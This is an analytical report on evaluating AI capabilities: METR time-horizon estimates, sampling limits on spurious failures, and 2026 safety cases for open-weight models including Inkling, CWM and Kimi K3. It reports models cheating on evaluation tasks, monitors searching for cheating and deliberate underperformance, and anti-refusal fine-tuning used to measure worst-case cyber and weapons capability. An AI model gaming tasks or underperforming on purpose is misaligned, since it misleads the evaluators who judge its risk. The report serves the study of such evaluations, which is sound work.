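The increase was well within the confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR (2026) puts the usual error in its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction. Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR expected removing other spurious failures to raise the estimate somewhat further, but not enough to affect its conclusion about risk.

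METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it examined only failures. A faulty task can also let a model succeed when it shouldn't, and reading failed runs won't reveal that. When METR looked for cheating in the same evaluation, it found 14 cases in 385 runs and marked them as failures, which cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. In percentage terms, this correction was about as large as the one for faulty tasks, but in the opposite direction. Even successes without cheating can be worth less than they seem. On 18 real programming tasks, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use without further changes.

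Cheating affected the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol much more. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. A cheating run is hard to classify because it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR believes the prompt and the task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. If so, some of these runs may be spurious failures, and the lowest figure may understate what the model can do.

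### How much could remain after reading a sample

Suppose that a model fails 60 of 100 tasks. Reviewers pick 30 of the failures at random, read them and find none spurious. If a share p of all such failures were spurious, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. A convenient approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number read, here 3/30 or 10%. Up to about six of the 60 failures could therefore still be spurious, and the score could be 46 where the assessor measured 40.

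The rule is slightly too cautious for these 100 tasks, because reviewers have already confirmed that half of the failures are real. If five of the 60 failures were spurious, a random sample of 30 would include none of them only 2.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% if four were spurious. The limit is therefore four tasks, which gives a score of 44.

Finding a few spurious failures changes the result a lot. If three of the 30 were spurious, the best estimate would again be 10%, or six tasks, but the upper limit would rise to about 24%, or roughly 14 tasks, so the score could be as high as 54.

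These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every spurious failure they read. If they recognise only half, the rule gives 3/(30 × 0.5), or 20%. Twelve failures could then be spurious even though the reviewers found none, and the score could be 52. The limit would be meaningless if reviewers chose the shortest or clearest transcripts instead of a random sample.

### What makes the judgement reliable

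METR expects attentive people without specialist knowledge to spot most of the habits that cause spurious failures. Specialists are more useful for deciding whether a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge, which the right document might supply, or a mistake in reasoning. Crashes can also require judgement. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, METR ignored runs that ended in server errors, but warned that the agent had probably caused some of them, so excluding them might have inflated the agent's score.

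Two reviewers can sort the same failures separately and compare results, but a high rate of agreement may mean little when one category is much larger than the other. If each reviewer calls 90% of failures real, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so 85% agreement would be hardly better than guessing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that several people check runs flagged for possible cheating, but gives no rate of agreement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) at least records how firm each judgement was. In 800 runs on research tasks, it counts 552 established cases of circular validation and 16 qualified ones. The counts for omitted limitations are 498 and 143, which suggests that this fault is harder to judge.

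The evidence on AI readers comes mostly from searches for cheating. In the Codex-Max evaluation, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models. A similar search for deliberate underperformance flagged seven runs, all false alarms. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports a very high false positive rate and describes using AI only to choose runs for people to read. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but missing a spurious failure is worse because no human will then see it.

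Repairing the supposed cause of a failure tests a judgement more directly. In systems of several AI agents, *DoVer* (2025) changes the step that supposedly went wrong, runs the task again, and marks the explanation as validated, partially validated, refuted or inconclusive. *EvalRx* (2026) settles the explanation before testing the repair on held-out cases, so nobody can adjust the explanation to fit the result.

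Reruns with a repair should be compared with reruns without it, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 59% chance of at least one success in four more attempts (1 − 0.8⁴) even if the repair does nothing. A correct repair can also appear to fail because the run had a second fault. In the AutoResearch study, the three most common faults each appeared in more than 77% of runs, so at least 38% of runs must have had all three. The possibility of further faults also weakens METR's option of counting a run with a spurious failure as a success, since the model might have failed later anyway.

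### Fixes that nobody thought of

Reviewers can recognise a failure as fixable only if they can think of the fix. METR acknowledges that the method may underestimate a model if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, or if reviewers put a failure in the wrong category. For example, Khatri and colleagues raised the limit of a training run by changing the arithmetic precision. Someone reading the failed attempts would have seen wrong answers to mathematics problems and probably called them real failures.

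Adding reviewers or enlarging the sample would not help much if all the reviewers had the same blind spot. METR accepts that a team trying 100 different strategies might find a large improvement within a week. It therefore asks assessors to declare only that they know of no approach that would predictably produce one. It also recommends a safety margin for later improvements. METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agents to estimate how large those improvements might be.

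Reading the failures at least shows where to try next, which a flat training curve does not. If 20 of the 60 failures in the invented example came from the model losing track of earlier information, the next team could start with a better memory tool. If the model still failed those 20 tasks with several such tools, the team would have more reason to think that an attacker would fail to get it through them too.

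## Inkling and Kimi: what was tested around open-weight releases in 2026

Two American developers, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, published safety accounts of open-weight models in 2026. Both did less fine-tuning than OpenAI had done on gpt-oss a year earlier, and neither describes training its model for a dangerous field. They argued instead that their models would add little to what anyone could already download.

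### Meta's reason for leaving fine-tuning out

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers CWM, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, though it says it intends to explore such training in later evaluations. But novices can download versions that more skilled people have fine-tuned, so assuming a non-expert attacker does not rule out the use of maliciously fine-tuned models.

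Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models from 2025, including gpt-oss-120b. Each model ran in the same simple agent, with ten attempts per challenge and 15 minutes per attempt. CWM solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, and the others solved between 7 and 11. On 12 private challenges that involved breaking into compiled programs, CWM solved one and the others solved one or two. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines, even though Meta gave them the correct result of each step they failed. In chemistry and biology, CWM scored level with or below the other models. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to increase risk meaningfully.

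Giving every model the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but poor tools can lower every model's score. In Meta's test, gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5% of the Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports 49.5% for gpt-oss on the same benchmark. CAISI does not say which size of gpt-oss it used, and the two set-ups may differ in other ways, so the exact difference means little. Meta acknowledges that it may have underestimated the models by using basic tools. It also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes outlined a strategy without carrying it out, possibly as a mild form of refusal. If another set-up can nearly double a comparison model's score, CWM's own 25% is a poor guide to what an attacker could get from CWM.

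### Inkling's three lines of evidence

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the internal tests, outside tests and fine-tuning study behind both releases.

The internal tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered general misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Thinking Machines reports that the results were in line with those of other open-weight models, but gives no scores.

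Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and cyberattack capabilities, so its work is the most relevant to what an attacker could reach. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The company does not say how long FAR.AI had for testing or whether FAR.AI fine-tuned the model.

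Thinking Machines introduces its fine-tuning study as a way to "elicit worst-case capabilities", but the study it describes consists of anti-refusal training. The company trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and cyber tests. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) call these versions "refusal-suppressed variants". The variants gave no new help with the tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Neither the model cards nor the company's description of the study mentions training on biology or hacking tasks, though Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning and presumably had the means to do it.

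### What removing refusals measures

Anti-refusal training recovers the points a model loses by declining to answer. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 test questions and gets half of the other 80 right, for a score of 40. If it stops refusing and also gets half of those 20 right, its score rises to 50. Training on the subject might then raise the score to 52 or to 80, and the ten-point gain from ending refusals can't be used to predict which.

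Some models have hardly any refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that a few repeat attempts were enough to get past this. A helpful-only version of either model would probably score about the same on those tasks as the released one.

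How often a model refuses also depends on the prompts. The Inkling card reports two tests of how models handle harmful requests, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 99.5% on StrongREJECT but only 54.1% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS. Inkling scored 98.6% and 78.0%. Models that differ widely in refusals can still have nearly equal scientific ability, at least as measured by the science questions in GPQA Diamond, where K2.5 scored 87.9% and Inkling 87.2%.

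Earlier experiments give conflicting evidence about how much Thinking Machines may have missed by stopping after this step. Training the password-locked model Oak on the task itself revealed far more than anti-refusal training did, but Oak had a deliberately hidden skill, and nothing suggests that Inkling has one. Training gpt-oss on biology data added little. Inkling might have gained just as little, but it is a different and much larger model, and nobody has published this experiment on it.

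Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits. One suggested topic is how a model's safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or training effort. The company writes that OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a useful starting point but leaves the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk "poorly understood".

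### The argument from added risk

Thinking Machines did not need to know Inkling's ceiling to make its main argument. It says its decision primarily addressed whether the weights would add material risk to what existing open-weight models already pose. Let K_old(a) be the highest capability attacker a could get from models already available, and K_new(a) the highest from the new model. The release then adds

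max(0, K_new(a) − K_old(a))

to the attacker's capability. If K_new(a) is no higher than K_old(a), the release adds nothing by this measure, even if both are dangerously high.

The company's benchmark table supports this argument. GLM-5.2 was available before Inkling and beat it on all ten reasoning and agent benchmarks for which the table gives both scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. Fine-tuning Inkling would have to close a large gap, and an attacker could fine-tune GLM-5.2 too.

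Factual knowledge matters more in biology, and the models rank differently on it. Inkling scored 43.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, which is above GLM-5.2's 38.1% but below the 57.0% of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model. Kimi K2.5 and its successor K2.6 could already read images, and both scored higher than Inkling on MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images. These general benchmarks may not cover the skills an attacker cares about, but they make it plausible that Inkling added little.

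The argument assumes that further training would not move the new model ahead of existing ones. Thinking Machines compared models as released, or with refusals removed, whereas the formula compares them at their ceilings. If an existing model scores 60 and a new one 57, but an attacker could add 5 points to the first and 12 to the second, the new model would end up ahead, at 69 against 65. Gains from training do differ between models. For example, training on solutions to hacking challenges improved some smaller Qwen3 models but not gpt-oss.

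Models with similar scores can also differ in how much they cost to run and adapt. Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering (80.2% against 77.6%). A compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on a single B300 processor, whereas the compressed Inkling needs at least four, so more people could afford to run and adapt the smaller model. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling would make harmful capability easier to use, including through customisation, but does not explain how it judged this.

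Thinking Machines acknowledges that a finding of no advance in dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier. The argument from added risk is most persuasive for a model well behind the best open one. It cannot justify releasing a model that is ahead of the best open one, because K_old(a) is then lower by assumption. It also doesn't show that the earlier releases were safe, or prevent a series of small advances from adding up to a dangerous model.

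### Kimi K3 and the models ahead of it

Moonshot's models moved into that leading position during 2026. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it solved 50.5% of the hacking tasks in CVE-Bench, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss. On Cybench, Kimi scored lower than gpt-oss, at 40.0% to 49.5%. K2 Thinking was therefore not clearly the best open model for hacking, and GPT-5, a closed model, scored well above both on each benchmark.

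Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported their first results from two tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

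| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| Tasks with full code execution (of 41) | none given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network (of 10) | none given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is full code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, but TechInformed explains that the benchmark gives credit for 16 separate capabilities on the way there. Training that got Kimi K3 further through these tasks could therefore raise its score even if it still failed to reach code execution. This makes ExploitBench more informative than the simulated networks on which gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero.

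According to the institutes, K3's one success in ten attempts on the simulated network indicates that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). AISI estimated the cost of a full-length run with GLM-5.2 at $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, though K3 may cost more, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

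Irregular also found that K3 improved on GLM-5.2. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, which simulates multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding flaws in real software, but solved none of them.

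### What fine-tuning might have added

Neither the government institutes nor Irregular describes fine-tuning K3. The institutes switched off safeguards on the American closed models so that refusals would not lower their scores, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore deals with refusals reasonably well, but it leaves out what an attacker could add by training K3 to attack browsers or by building a better scaffold. The institutes also ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

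In its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI says it did no elicitation specific to those models and probably underestimated their maximum capability "slightly". That may be right, but the institute gives no measurement to show that the gap is slight, and Wei and colleagues got large gains from an open model with less than $36 of computing.

AISI also points out that a model may stall on a simulated network because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles to carry out a long plan. Training on exploits might help with the first problem and a better scaffold with the second, but an assessor can't tell which to try from the average step reached.

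Distillation from a stronger model might also help K3 catch up. If it closed 40% of the gap, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry, K3 would achieve code execution on eight of the 41 tasks. This is only an illustration, since exploit writing may respond differently to training.

K3's size limits who could fine-tune it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, about 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b uses, so by the usual estimate, training it on the same amount of text would take about 20 times as much computing. A test without fine-tuning may therefore come fairly close to measuring the most dangerous capability that an attacker with very little money could reach. It is much weaker evidence of what a well-funded group could reach, or what a poor attacker could reach once such a group has shared its fine-tuned version.

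### Why a reference model from 2025 no longer settles much

GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, is the top open-weight model in cybersecurity and trails the best closed models by six to seven months, according to an October 2026 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

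Counting back from mid-October puts GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models of March or April 2026. OpenAI released o3, its reference model for gpt-oss, in April 2025. A developer who compared a leading open model with o3 today would be using a reference model about a year older than the closed models it matches. That year is especially important because AISI describes two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen.

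In August 2025, o3 could serve as a reference because OpenAI rated it below High and it mostly scored at least as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. A leading open model of late 2026 would probably outscore o3 in cybersecurity even without fine-tuning, so o3's rating could no longer show that the new model was below High. A newer closed model might score high enough, but its developer may already treat it as dangerous, as OpenAI has done with its newer models. There may therefore no longer be a suitable reference for the strongest open models.

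Old reference models remain useful for weaker releases. Meta's comparison of CWM with open models from 2025 still supports its claim that CWM adds little, because the models people can download have improved since then. The comparison can't show that CWM, or any of the models it resembles, is below a fixed level of danger.

Estimates of the lag also don't show how long defenders have before an attacker catches up. AISI measured it without specific elicitation, and fine-tuning an open model for cyberattack could shorten it. In work from October 2026, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed could afford a great deal of such work without training the model.

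Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, shows the same change in ordinary programming. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of the company's private software tasks, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a current closed model. On much longer tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1%. An open model can now beat a leading closed model from earlier the same year on some tasks and still be far behind newer ones on others, so whether a release looks risky can depend on the choice of test and reference model. Programming scores are also an imperfect guide to hacking ability, and they do not show what Ergo could do after training for cyberattack.

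### Delaying the weights

Some developers have begun to offer a model online before they publish its weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On 5 November, Thinking Machines made its next model, Inkling 2 Small, available through Tinker and said it intended to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). By 1 December, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small among open-weight models.

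Tinker lets customers fine-tune a model while Thinking Machines keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access. Before the weights are released, a trusted outside team could train the model for biology or cyberattack under secure conditions, and Thinking Machines could still stop the release if the results were worrying. The team would need time to gather data, try several methods and study the failures. Unless testers started well before Inkling 2 Small's launch, they would have had only the week between the launch and the planned release of its weights, well short of the 20 business days suggested in the European Union's Code of Practice.
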